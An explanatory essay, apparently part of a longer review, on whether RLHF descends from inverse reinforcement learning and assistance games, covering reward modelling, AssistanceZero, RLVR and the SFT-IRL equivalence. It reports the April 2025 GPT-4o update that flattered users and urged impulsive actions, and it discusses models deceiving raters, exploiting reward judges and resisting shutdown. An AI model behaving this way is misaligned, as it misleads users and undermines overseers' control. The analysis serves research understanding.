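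Asking people can avoid some of these errors. What the smoker says about smoking after thinking it over is probably a better guide to what he wants than what he does at the next bus stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation. This supports RLHF labels only if raters deliberate, and Christiano and colleagues' raters took only a few seconds. Also, unlike the smoker, a contractor is judging an answer given to a stranger rather than his own life.

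Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that either kind of preference should be the final target. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and two people who prefer the same answer for different reasons may want different things in the next situation. Some options are also too different to rank, such as staying poor in a democracy or moving somewhere comfortable without political freedom. A single score works well enough for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people will trade quality against price. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose aiming for the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what the user wants and leaves hard choices to the user.

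This proposal keeps the uncertainty in Russell's second principle but rejects his first, that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. It therefore only partly supports critics who want RLHF to return to the value-learning programme.

### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update

Everyday chatbot use produces evidence from people with a real interest in the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

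The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, so the ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed memory and data freshness, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm the ratings would have done alone.

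Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the model, but some of the company's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call.

The people who came closest to spotting the problem were staff whose job was to judge the model and who knew OpenAI's written standard for its behavior, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. In this case, paid judgment was better evidence than users' reactions, which counts against the view that RLHF went wrong simply by moving away from real users. It remains unclear whether paid judgment was also better evidence than conduct in the economist's sense, because OpenAI did not report changes in patterns of use separately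 from ratings. OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the release, before it decided to act.

The signals from a deployed chatbot fall on both sides of the line between stated and revealed preference.

| Signal | Kind of evidence | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Stated | Flattery, or a passing mood |
| Choice between two answers to the user's own question | Mostly stated, but partly revealed if the conversation continues from the chosen answer | A quick glance at long answers |
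| Rephrasing a question or closing the tab | Revealed | A closed tab can mean success or frustration |
| Returning daily, weekly or monthly | Revealed | Habit or dependence |

A thumbs rating is a statement of opinion, like a contractor's label, but the reward that explains it is more likely to be the rater's own, because the user asked the question and no guideline tells them what to value. Jeon and colleagues add that people praise and punish a robot relative to what they expected from it. If the same holds for chatbots, a user who has got used to compliments may give a thumbs-down to a frank answer that they would not have marked down a month earlier.

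Retention, or how often people come back, is the clearest case of revealed preference, because users spend their own time. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users have done what they came for. But OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This infers preference from choice, as Samuelson did. The inference is reasonable for a programmer who returns with a new bug each morning, but much weaker for someone who returns every night for reassurance. To tell the two apart, the company would need a model of how habit and dependence affect behavior. Researchers never worked out that part of IRL for open-ended conversation.

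OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with flattery that users soon tire of, but it will help less if the chatbot changes what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction with AI systems, and that measuring satisfaction cannot distinguish a system that respects users from one that has shaped their wants. A user who has learned to enjoy flattery will rate it highly and come back for more, and she may well tell OpenAI a year later that she is satisfied.

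## Whether RLHF descends from the value-learning programme

The word "absorbed" also implies that RLHF grew out of the value-learning programme and carried its ideas into practice. A shared formula can't establish that, because people can reach the same formula independently, as psychologists and economists did with the Boltzmann rule. Better evidence would be an acknowledgement by RLHF's inventors that they drew on the programme, or a reason to think they would have built something different without it.

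### The ancestors named in 2017

Christiano and colleagues start from Russell's worry about badly specified objectives, which they illustrate with a robot that has to scramble an egg. They cite him among those who had raised concerns about misaligned RL systems.

The method used by Christiano and colleagues has other origins. They write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, in which an algorithm learned from people's preferences between whole trajectories. Akrour and colleagues worked on small problems, where they could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with neural networks and the whole trajectories with short clips, and as a result collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

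The way Christiano and colleagues put questions to people closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. Wilson and colleagues treated the reward as the distance from an unknown target policy, and they simulated the human answers. Christiano and colleagues also list earlier experiments with feedback from real people, the oldest from 2009. The basic idea of training a machine on human feedback can't have come from cooperative IRL, which dates from 2016.

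Christiano and colleagues present Ng and Russell's IRL as the method to use when demonstrations are available. They set it aside because they wanted to cover behavior that people can recognize but not demonstrate. They also wanted a method that would work with non-experts, scale to large problems and use little of people's time. Their raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. These are practical reasons for preferring one kind of data, and none is an objection to the value-learning programme's account of what a machine should do with the data.

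The paper directly links its method to assistance games in a short remark in the review of related work. Christiano and colleagues say that the method "could also be seen" as a specific instance of cooperative IRL in which the human may only state preferences. This wording points out a resemblance, whereas they say that their method "follows" Akrour and Wilson.

The two lines of research overlap at one point, in the work of Fern and Tadepalli, who studied both learning from comparisons and machines that help a person with an unknown goal. Laidlaw and colleagues trace assistance games to the 2016 paper on cooperative IRL and to a 2014 paper by Fern, Natarajan, Judah and Tadepalli, which called them hidden-goal MDPs. The two lines therefore seem related, but neither seems to descend from the other.

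### Judging as an easier job than doing

A year later, three of the 2017 paper's six authors helped turn the method into a general research plan. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask how to create agents that behave as a user intends. Their approach keeps RLHF's two separate stages for learning *what* to achieve and *how* to achieve it.

The plan assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, since most people learn what others intend and machine learning has handled other fuzzy concepts well, such as the difference between a cat and a dog. It also assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Leike and colleagues note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. They think the assumption holds again if the user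 also wants an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

They also use the second assumption to argue against relying on demonstrations. In a long task, somebody has to work out which earlier actions led to the final result, which RL researchers call the *credit assignment problem*. A demonstrator has to solve it before the machine learns anything, while a judge can leave it to the machine. Their example of what judging makes possible is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human expert would have recommended that move, but anyone who can count the score at the end of a game can tell who won.

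Leike and colleagues list demonstrations as one form of feedback from which a network can learn a reward, alongside comparisons and examples of goal states. They don't present reward modeling as a branch of IRL. If anything, IRL is a special case of reward modeling in their account, which reverses the usual claim that reward modeling is a form of IRL.

Leike and colleagues also disagree with Russell about what makes a machine safe. One problem they want to solve is that a machine may have an incentive to stop people from switching it off. In the value-learning programme, the machine accepts the off switch because it is unsure what people want. Leike and colleagues expect the problem to disappear once the reward function is accurate enough to penalize such behavior. They argue that if aligned behavior is possible, some reward function makes it optimal. That is true, but it doesn't show that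 a user's feedback will lead a machine to learn that function, and they say that success isn't guaranteed.

### What an assistance game is

An assistance game, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, is an MDP with two players, a human $\mathbf{H}$ and an assistant $\mathbf{R}$. The game starts with a random draw of an initial state $s_1$ and of the *reward parameters* $\theta$, which stand for whatever the human wants. At each step both players act, the state changes, and both receive the same reward $R(s_t, a_t^{\mathbf{H}}, a_t^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$. They differ in what they know:

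$$\pi_{\mathbf{H}}(a^{\mathbf{H}} \mid s, \theta), \qquad \pi_{\mathbf{R}}(a^{\mathbf{R}} \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (s_1, a_1^{\mathbf{H}}, a_1^{\mathbf{R}}, \dots, s_t)$$

The human's policy depends on $\theta$. The assistant never sees $\theta$ and has to act on the history $h_t$ of everything that has happened so far. What counts is how well the two policies do together. If $r_t$ is the reward that both players receive at step $t$, and the game lasts $T$ steps, the aim is to make this expected total as large as possible:

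$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

Laidlaw and colleagues build on a result from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020). If the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant is the same problem as solving a *partially observable* MDP, in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is $\theta$, and the human is part of the environment. The human's actions give evidence about $\theta$, so a single policy has to both learn $\theta$ and help the human. RLHF separates these two tasks.

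For example, suppose an assistant is booking a train for someone who wants the morning train with probability 0.6 and the evening train otherwise. The right ticket is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 for the time and annoyance. Booking the morning train without asking is worth 6 on average. If the traveler answers correctly 90% of the time, asking and then following the answer is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$, so the best assistant asks. If the answers were right less than 70% of the time, it would book without asking.

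The assistant asks questions without being rewarded for asking, but this result depends on the 90% figure, which is a model of the human. By contrast, a system that learned its reward in advance from a crowd of travelers, 60% of whom preferred the morning, scores the morning ticket higher and books it for everyone, unless its raters were also shown the option of asking and preferred it.

### Is the 2017 system an assistance game?

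RLHF formally fits every part of the definition if we treat the human's feedback as actions that leave the robot's surroundings unchanged. The human can prefer the first clip, prefer the second, call them equal or decline to compare them. The fit is looser when we look at what each party does, and looser still for a chatbot.

| | Assistance game | The 2017 system | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
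| Who acts in the environment? | Human and assistant | The robot | The language model |
| What can the human do? | Anything the game allows | Compare clips | Raters write and rank answers; users take no part in training |
| Who knows the reward? | The human being helped | A contractor with a description of one or two sentences | Raters know the guidelines; each user knows their own aim |
| Who decides when to ask? | The assistant | A rule written by the researchers | The researchers |
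| When does learning about the reward stop? | When the game ends | When training ends | When the comparisons have been collected |

The row about asking matters most. An assistance game is a problem that a system can face without solving well. A robot that solved it would sometimes choose a movement because a human's verdict on it would be informative. The policy in Christiano and colleagues' system only maximized the predicted reward, while a separate rule picked the clips for humans to compare.

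Chatbots also introduce a mismatch between the raters, whose preferences determine the reward, and the users. The 2017 system had a single task, such as a backflip, and the person comparing clips knew the task. In an assistance game for chatbots, every conversation would begin with a new $\theta$, known only to that user. RLHF learns one reward from the raters and applies it to everyone. A language model reads the whole conversation, so its policy has the form $\pi_{\mathbf{R}}(a \mid h_t)$, and it can respond when a user corrects it. But training on one reply at a time rewards a clarifying question only if raters favor it.

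The remark was a fair description of the problem the 2017 system addressed, but a much less fair description of what developers later built. Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, cite the 2017 paper as an example of treating RLHF as a single-agent problem.

### A dispute about relevance in 2023

Similar structure doesn't show influence, and people close to Russell's group have disagreed about how much influence there was. In September 2023 Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at EleutherAI, published *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* on the Effective Altruism Forum. She argued, among other things, that alignment research had achieved little before there were capable models to study. As an example, she wrote that Russell's work on assistance games was "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning" (Belrose 2023). For support she linked to a review by Rohin Shah,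 a former student of Russell's, and to comments by the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

Daniel Filan objected the same day, saying that neither link supported the claim. (Filan had interviewed Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the cooperative IRL paper, on his podcast, AXRP (2021).) Turner's comment criticized the research programme without calling it irrelevant to deep learning. Shah's review said only that assistance games might require a shift in how people do AI. Filan replied that turning the field towards helpful chatbots in 2016 would also have required such a shift, yet research on language models was clearly relevant to deep learning then.

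Filan then asked Turner and posted his answer two days after the essay appeared. Turner did think assistance games were mostly irrelevant, "with moderate confidence". Filan disagreed, arguing that deep learning can be used for this kind of work as well as for anything else. Belrose had described Turner's view correctly, although the page she linked to didn't show it.

Shah rejected Belrose's account of his view. In his reply, he divided alignment into two problems, deciding what an AI system should do and getting it to do that. He argued that assistance games address the first and deep learning is a tool for the second, so the two methods are compatible. He and his colleagues had trained assistants with deep RL. He considered the second problem more pressing and was mildly against further work on assistance games.

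Shah also gave Russell some credit. Russell had attacked the practice of writing down fixed reward functions, which RLHF had since changed dramatically. Shah said that "a lot of early work" on RLHF took place at Russell's research center at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He also found ChatGPT and its rivals "very assistance-flavored", which he counted as a successful prediction. But he thought CHAI's work on cooperative IRL probably hadn't done much to cause this, and said the research therefore looked less useful in hindsight.

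Shah's doubt carries weight because he had worked on assistance games himself and had every reason to see them as influential. It is also consistent with the references in the 2017 paper. His credit to the center for early RLHF work is harder to reconcile with those references, because the paper names Akrour and Wilson as its models. Both statements can be true if he was crediting the center for work on learning rewards from people in general. In that case, Russell's group helped to develop the field that RLHF came from, but the group's own formalism had little to do with RLHF.

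*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, by another insider who interned at the center in 2017, gives a similar account. It describes a naive plan from the early and mid 2010s to collect a huge record of human behavior, such as the internet, use IRL to extract a reward function that represented human values, and then train an AI to maximize it. People knew at the time that the plan had many problems, and cooperative IRL was an attempt to address some of them by making the human an active participant.

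By 2022, according to the same retrospective, training a reward model on human preferences had become the default, but in a "much cruder form" than was proposed with assistance games. No human acted alongside the AI, and the method didn't allow for people being unsure what they want. (Cooperative IRL didn't allow for that either, since it assumes the human knows $\theta$. The intern's project was an attempt to relax this assumption.) The formalisms faded, according to the retrospective, because they were too hard to apply to large models and weren't very fruitful as theory.

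They were plausibly difficult to apply. Standard methods for partially observable problems kept an explicit probability for every possible value of the hidden variable. In the intern's project, that variable was the human's own uncertainty, so the robot needed a probability distribution over probability distributions. RLHF needed only a logistic loss and an RL algorithm.

### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft houses

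Two years after the forum exchange, Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether assistance games could be scaled up with deep learning. Their experiment had more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier ones. A player builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes adds 1 to the score, and each mistake subtracts 1.

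Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, the RL algorithm often used in RLHF, and the assistant learned to do almost nothing. This is because placing a block with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, while standing still earns 0. PPO also had to learn to predict the house and act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy signal. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then stop the human from building to do the work itself.

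Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. Such a search needs to know what each move will earn and what happens next, and here both depend on the hidden plan. So the network also learns to predict the plan and the human's next action. The search then scores each move by its average reward over the plans that the network considers possible:

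$$\hat R(h, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)\; \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

Here $h'$ is the history with the new actions added. If the network assigns an 80% probability that a cell should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.6. At 40% it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait and watch. Russell hoped uncertainty would produce this caution. The same mechanism can explain how the assistant handles corrections. In one episode it had built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

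The assistant also needs a model of how people build, which makes the experiment relevant to the theory of noisy choice. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared several models' predictions with what those people did. In the table, a lower loss means better predictions.

| Model of the builder | Loss in predicting people building alone | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes |
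|---|---|---|
| Planner that approximates Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation of the recorded sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The planner closest to Boltzmann rationality was by far the worst at predicting people's actions, and it built much faster than they did. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The researchers chose a combination of planning and imitation. RLHF and maximum-entropy IRL both assume Boltzmann rationality, so these results are a reason for caution about using that assumption for long tasks. They are only weak evidence about how someone chooses between two finished answers.

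Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained the way language models are. One learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type next. The other received further training to imitate a human expert who had acted as the assistant, which corresponds to the supervised first step of RLHF. Each worked with the simulated builder.

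| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Next-action prediction | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Tests with real people gave similar results. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were done in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Participants rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

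These results are evidence against the claim that assistance games can't work with deep learning. They don't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the experiment has no full RLHF baseline. The researchers left it out because a rater would struggle to judge single actions such as moving left instead of up. The imitation-trained assistant was also at a disadvantage, since an expert assistant took part in only half of the 18 recorded sessions, while AssistanceZero could practice in simulation for as long as the researchers chose.

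More important for the value-learning programme, the simulation supplied the true plan during training. AssistanceZero learned to infer which of a known family of houses a person wanted. Nobody has a comparable data set of everything people might want from a general-purpose assistant, or a function that scores how well the assistant provides it.

### Russell's view of RLHF

Russell co-wrote the AssistanceZero paper, which treats RLHF as a rival, not a descendant. Besides the complaint about uncertainty, Laidlaw and colleagues object that RLHF can reward a system for deceiving raters into approving unhelpful behavior. They cite *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), another paper Russell co-wrote, on what goes wrong in RLHF when people see only part of what a system does. They also argue that training a model to produce single, highly rated replies discourages it from asking clarifying questions.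 These are joint papers, so they may not match Russell's personal emphasis, but they strongly suggest that he does not see RLHF as carrying out his programme.

Russell has continued to work on the alternative, assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which he wrote with Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. The human sees the state of the world, but the assistant sees only the human's actions. The paper gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting, measured by how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

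Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a replacement for RLHF for language models, in which a conversation is the game and each message is an action. The reward parameters would be written descriptions of tasks. One language model would play a user with a given task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, because the task is hidden from it and the reward comes only at the end. It would also gain less from fooling the user, since the judge knows the real task. For programming, hidden test cases could replace the judge, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

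The sketch restores the second player and the uncertainty, but its evidence about people would come from a simulated user and a list of tasks that somebody has to write. Like a reward model, the judge would be a learned proxy for what people want, and an assistant could learn to exploit its mistakes. Hidden test cases are harder to exploit, but they cover only wishes that a programmer can turn into a test.

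## Training signals that are not pairwise comparisons

Developers also train language models on signals other than raters' comparisons. These signals are useful for testing the definitions because developers infer a reward from behavior in some cases and write one themselves in others.

| Training signal | Does anyone infer a reward? | Whose behavior is the evidence? | Is it IRL? |
|---|---|---|---|
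| Human comparisons | Yes | The raters' | As an inference problem |
| An AI's comparisons under written principles | Yes | The AI judge's | As an inference problem, but about the judge |
| A rubric scored by a model | Usually not | Nobody's | No |
| An automatic check of mathematics or code | No | Nobody's | No |
| Demonstrations, used for supervised fine-tuning | Only implicitly | The demonstrators' | Under certain assumptions |
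| Demonstrations, used to learn an explicit score | Yes | The demonstrators' | Yes, as an inference problem and as a class of methods |

None of these signals alone amounts to the value-learning programme, which also requires a model of how people behave and a system that stays open to correction.

### Comparisons made by an AI

In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a language model reads two answers and a written principle, for instance that the less harmful answer is better, and picks the answer that better fits it. The developer then trains a reward model on these picks in the usual way.

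The choice set still has two options, and a hidden score still explains the noisy choice between them. But the chooser is now an AI, so the score describes what the AI judge favors. What people want affects the score only indirectly, through the principle a person wrote and the human text and ratings used to train the judge.

An AI judge is easier to study than a human rater. When a rater prefers the cautious answer to a question about a skin mole, a developer can't easily tell whether she is following the guidelines or her own taste. With an AI judge, the developer can rewrite the principle, rerun the same pairs and see which verdicts change. The developer can also read the judge's probabilities directly, which leaves less to infer. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 80%, the Bradley-Terry reward gap between the two answers is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, and one query is enough to find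 it. The reward model is then mostly a copy of the judge that takes less compute to run.

Some newer reward models work partly like judges. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles and a critique of an answer before scoring it. It can do this several times for the same answer and combine the results by voting. Here even the principles may come from a model, so the score is one step further from anything a person chose.

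### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. For the question about the mole, it might give 3 points for listing the warning signs, 2 for recommending a doctor and 1 for not guessing at a diagnosis. An answer that does the first two but guesses at a diagnosis gets 5 out of 6. A language model usually decides which criteria an answer meets. The points reflect how much each criterion matters, and they are set before anyone looks at a choice.

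*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) mentions a method in which a strong language model writes the rubrics and a model then scores answers against them. The reward is still written rather than inferred, even though a model writes it. If a developer instead set the points for each criterion so that the totals matched raters' past verdicts, the reward would be inferred. Ziebart and colleagues made the same kind of inference about taxi drivers, using left turns and miles of highway instead of rubric criteria.

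An automatic check requires no judgment. One of the tasks in *Escaping the Verifier* is Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, it might write 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. A program evaluates the expression and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Training on checks like this, or on whether code passes its tests, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

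Sun and van der Schaar partly dispute this distinction. They write that even in mathematics, no oracle says which answers are correct, so the reward still has to come from data. Somebody does have to supply an answer key, but the key is evidence about the problems, whereas a demonstration or a comparison is evidence about a person. The key's entries would be the same whether or not the person who compiled it loved elegant proofs.

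RLVR therefore returns to Russell's standard model, and his objection to that model applies, since code can pass every test and still not be what the user wanted. The dispute over whether RLHF absorbed or abandoned IRL doesn't arise for RLVR, because RLVR doesn't infer what anyone wants.

### How much training still uses human comparisons

In early 2025, Swamy and colleagues wrote that developers of the most capable models almost always learned a reward model, for example from human preferences, and then ran RL against it. By the end of that year, the emphasis had shifted for some skills to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Cai and colleagues credit RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning and call it the standard method for teaching models to reason at length. They describe RLHF as a popular approach for work that no program can check, such as analytical writing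 or open-ended research, but say that collecting the preferences is slow and expensive.

In 2026 Wiliński and colleagues still listed preference judgments as one of three sources of supervision for alignment, alongside demonstrations and verifiable outcomes. Human comparisons are therefore still used, though they have a smaller role than before in mathematics and code, and AI judges are an alternative elsewhere. These accounts name the methods in use but not their proportions, and companies publish too little about their training to estimate how much of it depends on human raters.

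### Fine-tuning as imitation

Researchers still use the name IRL without much argument when they learn a reward from demonstrations. Most developers use demonstrations only for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first step of RLHF. Sun and van der Schaar, in *Inverse-RLignment*, point out that SFT is what roboticists call behavior cloning. The program cuts each expert answer into a series of small examples. After "The color of the", the right next word is "sky". After "The color of the sky", it is "is". Training then minimizes

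$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the expert's next token and $y_{<t}$ is what the expert had written so far.

The weakness is that $y_{<t}$ comes from the expert's text during training but from the model's own output in use. Suppose the model has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the expert never would. A 100-token answer then has only a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of avoiding such errors, and the demonstrations don't show how to continue after one. Many IRL methods evaluate whole answers that the learner writes during training, so it also gets feedback on text that no expert wrote.

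### When fine-tuning coincides with maximum-entropy IRL

Imitation and IRL are closer than this contrast suggests. Maximum-entropy IRL gives a demonstrated answer $y$ the probability $e^{r(x,y)}/Z(x)$ and looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Suppose the reward can be any function at all, and take the language model's own log-probability as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

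Then $e^{r(x,y)}$ is the probability of the answer, and $Z(x)$ is the sum of the probabilities of all possible answers, which is 1. This removes the partition function that made IRL so computationally demanding for text, so maximizing the IRL likelihood is the same as minimizing the SFT loss.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a more detailed version with one reward per token. They start from a form of IRL whose objective depends on a function $Q$, which gives the long-run value of each next token:

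$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(s_0)\right], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The best policy for this $Q$ satisfies $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Substituting this into the sum cancels the intermediate values and leaves $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is the SFT loss with the sign reversed. The proof assumes that the current state and the added token determine the next state, that later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and that there is no extra penalty on the size of the reward.

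Similar reasoning applies to the initial training of a language model on raw text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that next-token prediction also solves an IRL problem, provided that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. Much of the text on the internet does not meet that condition.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at the same place from the other direction. They rewrite an IRL method as the SFT loss plus one extra term:

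$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\,\big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $v$ is a learned estimate of a state's value, $s'$ is the next state, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the extra term, not RLHF's drift penalty. The expression inside the square is, up to scale, the reward the model implies for a token, so the extra term discourages large rewards. Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only ordinary fine-tuning.

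### What the equivalence is worth

If experts answer a prompt with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, fine-tuning learns those frequencies, and the equivalence converts them into a reward gap of 1.39. The gap adds no information to the frequencies. It also depends on treating the experts as Boltzmann choosers, who aim for the better answer, A, and write B only by mistake. The experts may well consider both answers perfectly good and happen to write A more often.

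The reward that Ziebart and colleagues learned with IRL was more than a restatement of the data, because they allowed it to depend only on a few features of a route. A driver's choice in one part of Pittsburgh therefore affected what the model predicted in another.

Experiments suggest that the reward implicit in plain fine-tuning is not very useful as it stands. Wulfmeier and colleagues added up the implied rewards over each whole answer and checked whether better answers had higher totals. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

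| Task and measure of quality | IRL version | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overlap with a reference summary | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Translation, overlap with a reference translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics, correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The IRL version here had also trained partly on the model's own answers, which the researchers found important for getting consistent correlations.

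Li and colleagues had to adjust the implicit reward before using it, because log-probabilities are never positive and a model that maximizes their sum learns to stop early. They subtracted the log-probability that a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning assigned to each token. The difference measures how much the second half of training raised that token's probability. In one example, they changed the multiplier in an overtime pay calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, and the adjusted reward dropped at the wrong digit.

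They then ran RL on the adjusted reward with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The resulting models won 55 to 67% of comparisons against the fine-tuned models they started from, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without the subtraction, they won 40 to 51%, so in most cases RL made the models worse. The adjusted reward has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, which Razin and colleagues found to depend heavily on exact wording, so it may not work well on answers phrased differently.

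Wulfmeier and colleagues report that the IRL version improved task performance slightly and the variety of answers more, in models of up to 3 billion parameters and in one version of Google's PaLM 2. Each training update took about 30% longer for the 3-billion-parameter model. That is little extra time compared with solving a full RL problem at every step, as older IRL methods required.

### A discriminator's score as the reward

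Most researchers use an adversarial method to get an explicit reward from demonstrations. One network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's answers from the language model's. The language model then trains to produce answers that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator learns from these new answers, and the two steps repeat.

With unlimited data, the best possible discriminator gives each answer the probability

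$$D(y) = \frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y) + p_M(y)},$$

where $p_E$ and $p_M$ are the probabilities that the expert and the model produce it. Sun and van der Schaar use $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as the reward, which works out as $\log(p_E/p_M)$.

| Answer | Expert's probability | Model's probability | Discriminator's output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
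| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −1.61 |

RL makes A more common and C rarer, as it should. But if the model went too far and wrote A 90% of the time, A's reward would fall to −0.41, and if the model matched the expert exactly, every reward would be 0. The reward measures the remaining difference between the model and the expert. This makes it an odd description of what the expert wants, because how much someone likes A doesn't depend on how often a language model writes it.

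The discriminator may also measure the wrong difference. The expert is usually a person or a stronger model, so a discriminator can succeed by detecting habits of spelling or layout. Sun and van der Schaar warn in *Inverse-RLignment* that a discriminator that detects who wrote an answer is a poor guide to the answer's quality. They suggest taking the positive examples from the language model after fine-tuning and the negative ones from the same model before it. The two sets should then differ mostly in what the model learned from the demonstrations.

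Self-play fine-tuning pairs each expert answer with one of the model's own and counts the expert's as the winner. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple variant of this method changes the model, on average, exactly as SFT does. Pushing down the model's own answers in proportion to how often the model writes them has no net effect, because the probabilities must add up to 1. So converting demonstrations into comparisons gains nothing by itself. Any benefit from training a discriminator more likely comes from the reward being simpler than the policy, which is the explanation Swamy and colleagues propose for RLHF.

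### PARED

PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), which Wiliński and colleagues published in July 2026, uses a very simple reward. Its discriminator takes eight numbers as input instead of the answer's text: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, five numbers for the mix of topics, and the length. A logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products estimates the probability that the answer came from the expert, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability.

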